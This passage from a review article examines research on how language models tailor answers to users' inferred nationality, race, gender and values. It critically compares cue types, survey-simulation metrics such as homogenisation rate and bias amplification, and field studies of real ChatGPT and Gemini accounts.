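Resck and colleagues also looked for the point inside the models where language begins to shift the answer towards a country. A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers, and normally only the last one produces an answer. The researchers converted each layer's intermediate result into a provisional answer and recorded which country it fitted. They paired each language with one country, such as Indonesian with Indonesia and Spanish with Mexico.

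In the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, at around layers 22 to 25, answers that fitted the paired country became much more common. Agreement between languages also rose there, perhaps because the provisional answers in earlier layers were close to random.

The same pattern could appear if the model came to favour certain countries in every language. To check this, the researchers measured how fast each country's share of the answers rose across the layers in each language. The rise was steepest in the paired language for seven of the eight countries, the exception being Algeria, which was paired with Arabic. In the other two models, the paired language was among the top two for six of the eight countries. Answers in several languages also leaned towards the United States.

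This is good evidence that language acts as a group cue, but it shows only where the effect appears, not what causes it. The researchers recommend experiments that change the internal signals directly. Their method also uses one country to represent each language, although Spanish and Arabic are each spoken in about twenty, so it can't show what happens to a Spanish speaker from Peru.

The researchers then trained the models to prefer the most common answer across the eight languages. This raised κ by 0.07 to 0.10, but in Llama it also reduced the share of answers that matched the specified nationality from 49.9 to 43.1 per cent. A modified version of the training recovered most of that loss. Consistency alone is not enough, because a model that gave Mexican users American answers in every language would be perfectly consistent. Resck and colleagues accept that adapting to the language is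 often appropriate when the model has no information about nationality.

### Three kinds of error

An answer adapted to a user's presumed background can go wrong in three ways:

- The model infers the wrong group. A Canadian called Mark asks how to celebrate a holiday and gets American customs.
- The model has the right group, but the trait does not fit the person. A student says that she is Asian, and the model recommends universities for their science programmes, although she wants to study theatre.
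- The trait fits but is irrelevant to the question. A model correctly infers from an earlier conversation that a user is conservative, then changes its answer about whether extreme weather is becoming more frequent.

Knowing Mark's nationality would correct the error about his holiday. More information about identity would not help the theatre student, whose group is already known. The model needs to find out what she wants to study. Learning more about the conservative user would not help either, because the facts about the weather are the same for everyone. The model needs to treat the question as unrelated to the user's politics.

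In the invented surname example, only 16 of the 48 errors affected people outside the group, so better guesses about nationality would have prevented at most a third of the errors.

The experiments are best at detecting when a chatbot infers the wrong group or applies an irrelevant trait. Pawar and colleagues knew which countries' lists each name came from, and Neplenbroek and colleagues knew what identity the user had stated. Kearney and colleagues chose questions to which the user's identity was irrelevant. But none of these experiments can measure how often a trait fails to fit a user whose group was inferred correctly, because the users are imaginary and have no real opinions or plans. Researchers need the views of real people to measure that.

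### Different cues for the same group

Most of these studies treat a name, a dialect or an earlier conversation as a signal of the user's group. If that were all these cues did, different cues for the same group should change the answers in similar ways. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this with 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and legal rights, built from questions that Kearney and colleagues had compiled. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. The imaginary users were Black or White American men and women.

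For every question, they calculated how much each cue changed the answer compared with no cue. They then measured how closely these changes correlated between different cues for the same race. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues shifted the answers in the same pattern.

| Cues compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Conversations from different collections | 0.92 |
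| Names and stated race | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other cues | 0.70 |
| African American dialect and other cues | 0.49 |

The way a prompt signalled race made more difference than which race it signalled. The average correlation was 0.98 when only the race changed and 0.66 when only the type of cue changed.

The choice of cue could also reverse a conclusion about bias. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three subjects, at least one cue produced significantly higher results for Black users while another produced significantly lower ones. A researcher who used only one type of cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the difference 32.4 per cent of the time.

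Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, report correlations between cues of 0.91 to 0.96, much higher than those Tonneau and colleagues found. They collected about 10.5 million responses from GPT-4o mini and from two sizes each of Qwen 2.5 (14B and 72B), Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The two sets of correlations measure different things, because Weeber and colleagues compared the answers themselves, which depend mostly on the question, while Tonneau and colleagues compared only the changes due to a cue.

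Weeber and colleagues also found that the choice of cue affects conclusions about groups. They looked for differences by age, gender and race in eight tasks, which gave 24 combinations. When the user stated an identity in the message, 20 combinations showed significant differences between groups. Nine did when the cue was real earlier conversations, and only one did when it was a name in the opening instructions.

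This is partly because the model rarely infers a group from some cues. Tonneau and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 prompts with cues for a Black user and asked it to guess the user's race. It answered "Black" for 99.3 per cent of the prompts that stated the user was Black, 9.7 per cent of those in African American dialect and fewer than 2 per cent of those in which the cue was an earlier conversation.

A cue can also change an answer without any detectable guess about race. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. Dialect signals race but also changes grammar and sentence structure, and a prompt's reading level helped to predict the answer for all three models in all three subjects.

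The lists of names gave very similar results, so Pawar and colleagues' method is probably reliable for names, but their figures may not apply to someone who writes "I am Korean". Names may also matter more for questions about food and customs than for the medical, legal and moral questions that Weeber and colleagues included.

The conclusions of Kearney and colleagues are more doubtful. Tonneau and colleagues used conversations from the same collection and found that those from Black and White users changed the answers in almost identical ways. The small differences that the Oxford researchers found might come from the topics people had discussed. But the two studies used different models, so the newer results don't refute the older ones.

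Dialect had little effect on recommendations in the study by Kantharuban and colleagues, but in the tests by Tonneau and colleagues its effects were very different from those of other cues. The two studies used different tasks and prompts. Kantharuban and colleagues varied selected features of grammar, whereas Tonneau and colleagues had GPT-5 nano translate the whole request into dialect.

The results also weaken the comparison between a chatbot and a trait list. A hospital handout gives a nurse the same entry on Asian patients whether she learned the patient's background from a surname, a form or an accent. The models did not respond consistently to Black or White Americans across different cues to their identity. The comparison works best when users state their identity, because the model then clearly registers the group. It works less well for dialect or earlier conversations, where an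 answer may change for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned about the group.

Neither Tonneau and colleagues nor Weeber and colleagues tested nationality, so different cues that a user is Nepali or Korean may produce more consistent results. Until researchers check, a company that tests its chatbot only with names could miss a difference between groups that appears when users mention their nationality or write in a dialect.

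## Models given a demographic profile and asked about values

The World Values Survey can supply the real opinions that the experiments with names and dialects lacked. People in dozens of countries have answered the same questions about religion, family, politics and work. Researchers can give a model a few facts about one respondent, ask it the survey questions and compare its answers with that person's.

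In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the demographic profiles of 1,000 respondents and asked about values. They conclude that a profile makes most models more accurate, but only by replacing the individual with a typical member of the group. That would confirm the prediction that group cues move answers towards a prototype. Most models' answers do stay close to group averages, but this could simply be because the profile contains so little information about the person.

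### The test and its measures

The 55 questions came from 11 subject areas, five from each. Every model answered them under three conditions:

- With no information, it answered from its "general perspective".
- With a profile, it knew the respondent's age, education, occupation, continent and social class, and whether they were an immigrant.
- With a dialogue, it saw a conversation about careers or investments in which GPT-5 had played the respondent and a smaller model had played the chatbot.

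The profile gives a continent instead of a nationality, so a clerk in Nepal and a clerk in Japan could have identical profiles. The study is therefore better evidence about demographic profiles in general than about nationality. One answer that Zhong and colleagues reproduce mentions that the respondent lives in Serbia, so some profiles may have been more specific than the description suggests.

They measured accuracy by correlation. If *h* is a respondent's list of 55 answers and *m* is the model's list for that respondent, then:

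value alignment accuracy = the average of r(*m*, *h*) over all respondents

Here r is Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two lists rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. A model can score well without any information about a respondent, because most people give high answers to some questions and low answers to others.

The second measure uses the group centroid, *c*, which is the list of median answers in the respondent's group (everyone with the same level of education, for example):

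homogenisation rate = the share of respondents for whom ‖*m* − *c*‖ < ‖*h* − *c*‖

The double bars stand for straight-line distance, and the rate is the share of people whom the model makes more typical of their group than they are. Zhong and colleagues calculated it for each of the six attributes in the profile and averaged the results. When they replaced the model's answers with those of another member of the same group, the rate was about 50 per cent. The method makes this human baseline almost inevitable, because either of two people drawn from a group is equally likely to be the more typical one. A model that gave everyone the exact centroid of their group would score close to 100 per cent.

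The third measure compares the gap between two groups in the model's answers with the gap between the same groups in real life:

bias amplification = d(*M*₁, *M*₂) / d(*H*₁, *H*₂)

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the centroids of the model's answers for the two groups, *H*₁ and *H*₂ are the centroids of the people's answers, and d is the sum of the differences on each question. A value above 1 means the model exaggerates the difference between the groups.

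### What the profile changed

| Model | Accuracy with no information | Accuracy with a profile | Homogenisation rate with a profile (%) | Bias amplification with a profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0 | 0.521 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3 | 1.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4 | 1.397 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 66.9 | 1.770 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 79.8 | 1.399 |
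| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2 | 1.457 |

Profiles raised accuracy in five of the seven models. GPT-5.1, the most advanced of them, improved only from 0.584 to 0.613, and it portrayed 80.8 per cent of respondents as more typical of their groups than they were. The five models that improved differed widely in accuracy without profiles, but all scored between 0.605 and 0.617 with them. This may be because a profile holds limited information about a person and all five models extracted most of it.

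To test whether the homogenisation depended on the groups, Zhong and colleagues ran a permutation test. They shuffled the group labels at random, so that a 60-year-old might be placed in the youngest age group, and recalculated the rate. They repeated this 10,000 times for each model and attribute, then measured how many standard deviations the real rate lay above the average shuffled rate. GPT-5.1 averaged 5.43 standard deviations. The five models that gained accuracy also passed the test on all six attributes.

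The test shows that these models use the profile, because their answers are closer to the centroid of the person's own group than chance would explain. It doesn't show that they use it badly, since a model with an accurate idea of what people of different ages believe would also pass. GPT-5.1's answers for two age groups differed more when the groups were further apart in age, but an accurate model's answers would too.

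Qwen2.5-7B had a homogenisation rate of 69.4 per cent, but it passed on only three attributes and averaged 1.66 standard deviations. Shuffled labels must often have produced a rate nearly as high, so much of the model's closeness to the centroids probably comes from giving middling answers whatever the person's group.

### When the group average is the best guess

Suppose that four people in a group answer a question with 2, 4, 6 and 8, and that a model knows only which group they belong to. It has to give all four the same answer, or vary its answers at random. For any single answer *a*, the average squared error is:

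variance of the group + (group mean − *a*)²

The mean and variance here are both 5, so answering 5 gives the smallest possible error. The median, which Zhong and colleagues use for their centroid, is also 5. The best answer for a model with no other information therefore has a homogenisation rate of 100 per cent, because all four people are further from the centroid than the model is.

The table compares this with other sets of answers to the same four people.

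| Model's answers | Average squared error | Homogenisation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 (each person's own answer) | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 (the group mean) | 5 | 100 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 (an exaggerated picture of the group) | 9 | 50 |
| 8, 6, 4, 2 (the right variety, given to the wrong people) | 20 | 0 |

Perfect answers and the worst answers in the table have the same homogenisation rate. The exaggerated picture scores 50 per cent, the human baseline, although it is less accurate than the group mean. The rate can therefore be high when a model guesses sensibly and low when its answers are confused.

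Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest homogenisation rate in the study, but this may reflect confusion, since it also had the lowest accuracy when given a profile. In one example, it had to choose how much confidence a 57-year-old Serbian clerk had in elections. After one of the dialogues, it picked the option for "a great deal" and explained that this option meant "none at all".

The group mean is still not a good basis for advice. The people who answered 2 and 8 are each three points away from it, and applying it to them without checking is stereotyping as health-care trainers define it. But a nurse filling in a questionnaire for a patient she had never met would also use the group mean, even if she held no essentialist beliefs. The survey format also doesn't let the model ask questions. To show that a model has an essentialist picture of groups, researchers need evidence that it portrays members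 as more alike, or the groups as more different, than its lack of information can explain.

### Signs of exaggeration

Bias amplification comes closer to providing this. Suppose a second group in the example answers 4, 6, 8 and 10, with a mean of 7. A model that gave each group its own mean would reproduce the true gap of two points, and its bias amplification would be 1. If it answered 3 for the first group and 9 for the second, it would triple the gap. Its average squared error would then be 9, which missing information can't explain, because a model that ignored the groups and answered 6 for everyone would have an average squared error of 6.

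Five of the seven models had values above 1, meaning they exaggerated the differences between groups. Llama 3.1 70B was barely above 1, while QwQ-32B made groups seem 77 per cent more different than they were. GPT-5.1, the most advanced model in the study, was slightly below 1, which fits cautious guessing at least as well as caricature. But this value is an average across many pairs of groups, so the model may have exaggerated some differences and understated others.

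Qwen2.5-7B is the clearest case of a profile making a model's answers worse. Its accuracy fell from 0.599 with its default answers to 0.550 with the profile, so it must have made wrong inferences from the profile. It also exaggerated the differences between groups by about 40 per cent. Zhong and colleagues cite this model as proof that homogenisation does not come from a search for accuracy. The permutation test weakens that argument, because the model's homogenisation was only loosely connected to the groups.

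A better test would compare each model with a method that uses the same information and cannot add stereotypes of its own. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) built such a method in *When Synthetic Users Fail* for 16 World Values Survey questions in 63 countries. Their lookup table took a person's country, age group, sex, education and type of settlement, and returned the most common answer among similar people in a separate half of the data. The table was right 38.8 per cent of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models were right 17 to 25 per cent of the time when they had the same details and gave a single answer. If the models had erred only because they lacked information about the individual, they should have matched the table.

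Chen and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in answers a characteristic such as country explains, for models and for people. With single answers, this comparison has the same weakness as the homogenisation rate. If a model gave every person their country's average answer, country would explain all the variation, even though the model had not exaggerated any difference between countries. Asking for a probability for each possible answer is fairer, because the model can then show how much people in a country disagree. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still exaggerated differences between groups when it answered this way. Characteristics such as country or education typically explained about ten percentage points more of the variation than they do among people, and the excess was statistically significant in 26 of 28 cases.

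Sonnet, the more capable model, exaggerated differences between groups more than the smaller Haiku did. On whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points, while Sonnet's single answers differed by 74. Some of that gap comes from asking for a single answer, because a slight difference in which answer is most likely can move every answer for a group to the other side of the scale.

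A test with American profiles had a similar result. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that political party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in models' answers as in people's, and that models' answers varied less within each party than people's did.

### Conversations in place of a profile

Zhong and colleagues found that the homogenisation rate fell in all seven models when a dialogue replaced the profile. The average fell from 66.2 to 43.8 per cent, and the rate for GPT-5.1 fell from 80.8 to 32.4 per cent. They suggest that a short list of labels prompts a model to retrieve a group prototype, while a conversation mixes the same facts with details that distinguish the individual.

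But answers that differed more from the group's typical answers were not necessarily closer to the individual's own. With the dialogues, GPT-5.1's accuracy was 0.539 for careers and 0.574 for investments, both lower than its 0.584 with no information about the respondent. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.532 on both, compared with 0.547 with no information, and the two smallest models also did worse than their own defaults. Qwen2.5-72B was the most accurate of the seven models with the dialogues, and it also stayed closest to the groups, with a homogenisation rate of 71.7 per cent.

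The way the researchers made the dialogues helps to explain this. GPT-5 played each respondent from the demographic profile and invented any other personal details. In the example from Serbia, the clerk asks whether a certificate in Excel, bookkeeping or project administration would raise his pay fastest. A real clerk's question might reveal something about his values, but this one could reveal only what GPT-5 imagined such a clerk would ask. The dialogue also gives more precise information about the group, because it names Serbia where the profile gives only "Europe".

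The instructions also differed. The model was told to tailor its answer to the user's situation when given a profile and to "adopt the user's perspective" when given a dialogue. This difference in wording may explain some of the change between the two conditions.

For three models, the researchers cut 200 of the career dialogues short to see how much conversation it took to lower the rate. The figures are percentages.

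| Model | Profile | One turn | Three turns | Five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 80.5 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.7 | 61.6 | 56.8 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.9 | 77.3 | 73.7 | 72.9 |

Neither the wording of the instructions nor the amount of demographic information can fully explain GPT-5.1's fall. The model hardly changed until the dialogue was complete, yet the user's first message already contained 71 per cent of the demographic words. Zhong and colleagues think that individual detail builds up until it outweighs the prototype. The longer conversation about certificates and salaries may also simply have interfered with the model's survey answers. Zhong and colleagues do not report accuracy for the shortened dialogues, which would help to separate these explanations.

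They also tested the models on 80 real conversations from PRISM, a collection of exchanges between people and chatbots. When GPT-5.1 was given a conversation instead of a profile, the average distance of its answers from the group centroid rose from 1.775 to 1.979. The distance also rose for Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3, while a smaller rise for Llama 3.1 70B could have been chance. Using real conversations answers the objection that GPT-5 invented the users, but a more important objection remains. The check measured only how far the answers were from the group, not whether they were any closer to what those 80 people believed.

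### Statements about the person's own values

In a final experiment, Zhong and colleagues imitated a chatbot's memory by giving GPT-5.1 the demographic profile together with statements based on the respondent's own survey answers, such as "this user strongly values family". The homogenisation rate rose from 81.4 to 93.3 per cent. The researchers suggest that the statements gave the model further clues to the person's group, since values are correlated with demographic characteristics.

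The experiment can't establish this, though it would be a serious problem for chatbots that remember their users. Zhong and colleagues tested one model, kept the profile in place and gave no figure for accuracy, and they call the result preliminary. Homogenisation could also rise while accuracy improves. In the example of the four people, a model that changed its exaggerated answer of 3 to 5 would become more accurate, but its homogenisation rate would rise from 50 to 100 per cent.

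Other experiments suggest that statements about values contain useful information that a demographic profile lacks. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) turned survey respondents' answers into short descriptions of their values and had models answer other questions as those people. The models' average answers for each country were closer to the real figures than when the models had demographic descriptions. The improvement was largest for countries such as Ghana, on which models usually do badly. Adding a person's nationality to the description of their values made only a modest difference. Abels and colleagues warn that accurate averages do not imply accurate predictions for individuals.

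*ExpertIVS* (2026), which simulates individual respondents, likewise reports that demographic details add little once a model has a description of the person's values. The demographic details still help when the description doesn't cover the question.

### Prompts that name a country

The idea of correcting a model's cultural bias by naming a country is older than these studies. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) placed five OpenAI models on a map that social scientists use to compare 107 countries and territories. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" (an emphasis on economic and physical security) to "self-expression" (which includes tolerance of diversity). When the prompt named no country, all five models resembled English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was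 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

The researchers then told each model that it was an average person born and living in a given country. For GPT-4o, the average distance from the real population fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the match improved for 71 per cent of countries. The distance from Jordan fell to 0.36, but the distance from Finland rose about twelvefold, from 0.20 to 2.43.

In these prompts, researchers ask about the average person, so a model that gives the national average is doing what they want. The method can test whether a model has an accurate picture of a country, but not how the model treats someone who differs from that picture.

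Later studies confirm the general pattern. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) found that naming a country also helps models that anyone can download, including Llama 4 and Gemma 3. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) tested eight models on six countries with Hofstede's questionnaire. Overall, naming a country moved seven models' answers closer to that country's and moved Llama 3.1 405B's further away. When the prompt named France, every model's answers were closer to those of Americans than to those of the French.

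The studies disagree about whether models adjust their answers too much or too little when given a nationality. Luther and Brown think GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 adjusted too much, because their answers differed so widely between countries. Abels and colleagues found that Gemma 4 31B adjusted too little to match the countries it was imitating, and that its answers varied far less than those of real people. The two studies used different models and surveys, so both could be right.

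Small changes in wording also make such positions uncertain. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test without country names on 12 models. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map, and the other ten all fell in the self-expression half. But changing the tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, slightly more than the change for Finland. Tao and colleagues averaged results over ten wordings of each prompt, but all ten were neutral in tone.

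Asking a model to play a Jordanian also differs from telling it that the user is Jordanian, and the second is much closer to what happens in a chat. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on 101 survey questions and 13 combinations of language and country. In one version, the user wrote "I am from" and a country. In another, the model predicted how someone from that country would answer. The table shows how far each version moved the model's answers from its English default, and how much closer they came to real respondents' answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

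| Model | "I am from …": change | "I am from …": closer by | Prediction: change | Prediction: closer by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.166 | 0.007 | 0.261 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.150 | 0.018 | 0.209 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.168 | 0.038 | 0.238 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.169 | −0.007 | 0.255 | 0.034 |

When a user stated a nationality, the answers changed considerably but came little or no closer to those of the user's compatriots. Part of the change came from the language of the prompt, which on its own moved answers by 0.105 to 0.137. Three of the four models did much better when they had to make a prediction, so they contain more information about these countries than they use when answering someone from one of them. This may not be a fault, because the questions asked for the model's own view, and Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a user's nationality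 should change it.

The gains from prediction were largest on religion and smallest on topics such as trust in institutions. They were also larger for countries such as Jordan, India and China than for Britain, Canada and the United States. For the last three, Qwen3-235B's predictions were further from real respondents' answers than its default answers were. The defaults already matched these countries fairly well, so improving on them required small, selective adjustments, and the models were better at large, familiar contrasts.

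### Agreement among models and among people

A model's answers can match a country's average but show more or less agreement than there is among its people. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) examined this in *Carefully Considering Culture* using cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology for finding out whether a group shares a set of answers and what those answers are. The method correlates each respondent's answers with everyone else's, then calculates how much of the pattern a single factor explains. A high share means that the respondents share a set of answers. The method estimates that set by giving more weight to respondents who agree more with the rest.

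Pothugunta and Lalor applied it to ten countries and 12 subjects. For each country, ten models answered the questions with six different prompts, which gave 60 sets of answers to compare with those of real respondents. One measure was the share of questions on which the models' consensus matched the people's. The other was the difference in internal agreement:

difference in variance = share explained among models − share explained among people

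They averaged the results separately for five countries with little ethnic diversity, such as Japan and Germany, and five with more, such as Malaysia and Peru. They call these groups "single-culture" and "multi-culture", equating culture with ethnicity, which Kleinman and Benson criticised in medicine. The models agreed with one another more than people did in 18 of the 24 combinations of subject and group.

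The wording of the prompts explains some of this excess. Most of them asked how "someone from" the country would answer, so the 60 sets of answers were repeated guesses about one unspecified person, while the survey data came from many different people. On religion, the models' consensus matched the people's on every question in the diverse countries and on 80 per cent in the others. The models got the general answer right but left out the disagreement around it, as a model that gave everyone the group mean would do.

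On questions about hardship, such as going without food or medicine, the models agreed less than people did. The gap was largest in the less diverse countries, and the smallest models fitted especially badly. Limited ability may therefore explain the gap better than a mistaken idea of culture.

The results for science and technology are harder to excuse. The models again agreed with one another more than people did, but their consensus matched the human one on only 36 per cent of questions in the diverse countries and 48 per cent in the others. The size of the error is unclear, because these questions use a ten-point scale and a consensus that is one point out counts as a complete miss.

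## Personalised answers in real user accounts

People rarely give a chatbot a demographic profile before asking it what to cook. The information it has about them comes from scattered details, such as a saved name or a remark in an old chat, and it may use none of them. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues studied personalisation under these conditions in *Personalization Double Binds*. In April and May 2025, they surveyed 1,200 Americans about what they wanted chatbots to tailor, and had 800 people put a set of questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts.

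### What people wanted

The survey had equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. It covered 60 tasks, 46 of them from OpenAI's list of actual uses, with one specific question for each. Respondents saw 20 questions and ticked those for which they wanted an automatically tailored answer. They then chose what the chatbot should take into account: race, gender, age, or something else, such as occupation.

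About two-thirds of respondents wanted a tailored answer on what to make for dinner, compared with a fifth on how to fix computer code. Far fewer wanted the chatbot to consider race. Black respondents wanted answers tailored to their race on 16.7 per cent of the questions, and White respondents on 11.1 per cent. Women wanted answers tailored to their gender on 23.0 per cent of questions, and men on 19.9 per cent.

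Respondents also rated two worries from 0 to 10.

| Worry | Black | White | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overly generic answers | 6.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Stereotyped answers | 6.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.6 |

The survey's wording may have affected the results in the first row. Before the question about generic answers, respondents were told that internet users tend to be wealthier, more educated, suburban, and Asian or White, and that default answers might be aimed at this "mainstream user". This gave Black respondents a reason to worry about generic answers even if they never had before. The question about stereotyping had no such introduction, yet the gap between Black and White respondents was twice as large, at 2.8 points compared with 1.4.

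Some respondents saw a chatbot called Kate with a White woman's face, some saw one called Imani with a Black woman's face, and the rest saw no face. Both Black and White respondents wanted more race-based tailoring from the chatbot whose apparent race differed from their own. Wang and colleagues suggest that people might infer from the face whom the chatbot was designed for. They did not test this explanation, but it would fit the criticism that a chatbot's default answers reflect a particular culture.

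### What the accounts returned

In the field study, 400 people used ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) and 400 used Gemini (2.0 Flash), with 100 from each of the four groups on each service. They logged in, left personalisation on, pasted each of 13 questions into a new chat and copied the answers into a survey. Nine questions asked for recommendations, such as five cuisines, films or credit cards, and four came from standard tests of knowledge and ethics.

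To compare two groups, the researchers counted how often each item appeared in each group's answers. They then calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two sets of proportions. If *p* and *q* are an item's shares in the two groups and *m* is the average of *p* and *q*, the usual form is:

distance = √(½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*))

The distance is 0 if both groups receive the same items in the same proportions and 1 if they have no items in common. Two groups will differ a little by chance even if the chatbot ignores who they are, so the researchers checked each distance with a permutation test like the one Zhong and colleagues used.

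Most differences between groups were not statistically significant. The clearest exception was haircuts, which both chatbots tailored to gender. Gemini also recommended different credit cards and neighbourhoods to women and men. The cards it recommended to women had slightly lower annual fees, and the neighbourhoods had slightly lower incomes. American law prohibits advertisers from discriminating by sex in housing and credit, but it is unclear how that law applies to chatbots.

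A quarter of survey respondents wanted a haircut suggestion to take race into account, but the chatbots' suggestions varied little by race. Dinner was the subject on which most people wanted a tailored answer, yet ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of the 387 people who got a usable answer. Four people got Ethiopian food, three got Chinese and one got Vietnamese. No single answer was necessarily bad, since plenty of people of every background like Italian food.

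*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared answers from the same 800 accounts with answers to repeated requests made to the two models outside any account. Answers to all nine recommendation questions varied more in the real accounts. When asked for companies the user might like, for example, GPT-4o mini named Tesla 93 per cent of the time outside an account and 35 per cent of the time in real ones. The answers seldom differed by the user's race, and some of the variation may come from features of the apps rather than from anything about the user.

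Wang and colleagues also report that chatbots personalised more than people wanted on most of the seven questions that appeared in both studies. This finding is weaker because they measured personalisation as the share of a user's recommendations that fell outside the five most common answers, which includes chance variation. They also compared this share of recommendations with the share of people who wanted tailoring, which is a different kind of quantity.

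Dating app recommendations show how hard it is to tell an inference from a coincidence. ChatGPT recommended an app for queer people to 14 of its 77 queer users, or 18 per cent. It recommended Grindr, which is mainly for queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom identified as queer men. Since only 14 queer users received any such app, at least 46 of the 60 were not queer, which is about 14 per cent of all the non-queer users. ChatGPT may have made wrong inferences about these people, or it may have made none and listed apps that are often mentioned together.

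### Artificial users and real ones

Wang and colleagues then asked the same questions with artificial cues. They added either a statement such as "Keep in mind that I am Black", modelled on the experiment by Kantharuban and colleagues, or an introduction with a name such as Darnell Pierre or Emily Miller. When the identity was stated, GPT-4o mini recommended the film *Black Panther* to every user declared Black and to 6 per cent of those declared White. It recommended *Little Women* to every user declared a woman and to none declared a man. Gemini chose the same films for the same groups.

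Among the 400 real ChatGPT users, half of them Black, one person received *Black Panther* as a recommendation.

The two results answer different questions. How often a cue affects answers in ordinary use is the product of two shares:

share of answers affected = share of conversations in which the model has the cue × share of those in which the cue changes the answer

Laboratory studies put the cue in every prompt. Suppose that in real use a chatbot has a usable cue to race in 5 per cent of conversations and changes its answers in 40 per cent of those (these figures are invented). The cue then affects 2 per cent of all conversations, while a laboratory study would report 40 per cent. Both figures would be correct, but a company that took 40 per cent as the rate for all conversations would greatly overestimate how much its chatbot adapts to race. Wang and colleagues worry that such a company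 might overcorrect and remove differences that users want.

The artificial cue is also much stronger than a detail in a saved memory, because it sits beside the question and tells the model to consider it. Someone who writes "keep in mind that I am Black" before asking for a film is almost asking for a film about Black people. The real users gave no such instruction. Even users whose prompts said they were White received *Black Panther* more often than the real users did, so perhaps any mention of race makes the model more likely to recommend it, although the two tests differed in other ways.

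The field study does not refute the laboratory work, because it did not include people who mention their race in the message. They may well get the answers that the experiments produced. This matters for nationality because people often have practical reasons to mention it. A user who writes "I am Nepali" when asking about visas gives the chatbot the kind of cue that had strong effects in the laboratory.

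The choice of cue can also reverse a difference between groups. Tonneau and colleagues found this for race, and Weeber and colleagues found a similar reversal for age on one set of moral dilemmas, where stated ages and real earlier conversations gave opposite results.

### OpenAI's study of names

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), a study by OpenAI, used real requests but assigned the names. ChatGPT answered the same request for users with different names, such as John and Amanda, and a second language model judged whether any difference between the answers reflected a harmful stereotype. Because a model did the judging, researchers could study trends in private chats without reading them.

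OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) covered 66 tasks, six models and four racial or ethnic groups. It found that the quality of answers did not depend on the gender, race or ethnicity that a user's name suggested. Harmful stereotypes appeared in about 0.1 per cent of cases overall, and in up to about 1 per cent in some subject areas with older models. Requests to write a story produced them most often, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, had the highest rate.

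The results for race are less certain than those for gender. The judging model agreed with human raters more than 90 per cent of the time on gender, but less often on race and ethnicity. It also found fewer racial stereotypes than gender stereotypes, which could mean that there were fewer to find or that it missed more of them.

The measure also leaves out much of what critics of cultural competence objected to. If ChatGPT recommended Hindu mourning customs to a user called Shrestha, it would be making an unfounded assumption, but a rater might not call the answer harmful. Many requests, such as correcting grammar, also leave little room for cultural assumptions. Pawar and colleagues found larger effects of names partly because they asked about food, clothing and traditions. The rate could be one in a thousand across all requests and still be much higher on the few subjects where culture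 is likely to come up.

### Testing the double bind

Wang and colleagues argue that Black people and women face what the philosopher Sukaina Hirji calls an oppressive double bind, a choice in which every option makes the person part of their own oppression. If a Black user turns personalisation on, the chatbot may stereotype her, which the researchers call direct discrimination because it treats her differently based on her group. If she turns it off, she gets default answers that may suit White users better, which the researchers call indirect discrimination.

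Racial stereotyping was rare on these questions in the field study, although everyone had personalisation on and, by the argument, stereotyping was the harm to expect. A Black user who asked ChatGPT about dinner was unlikely to get a stereotyped answer, but got the generic one even with personalisation on. The problem was a failure to tailor, which turning personalisation off would hardly have made worse.

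The study also cannot show that generic answers served White users better, because the researchers did not ask participants how well the recommendations suited them. The claim of indirect discrimination therefore depends on other research about the Western slant of default answers.

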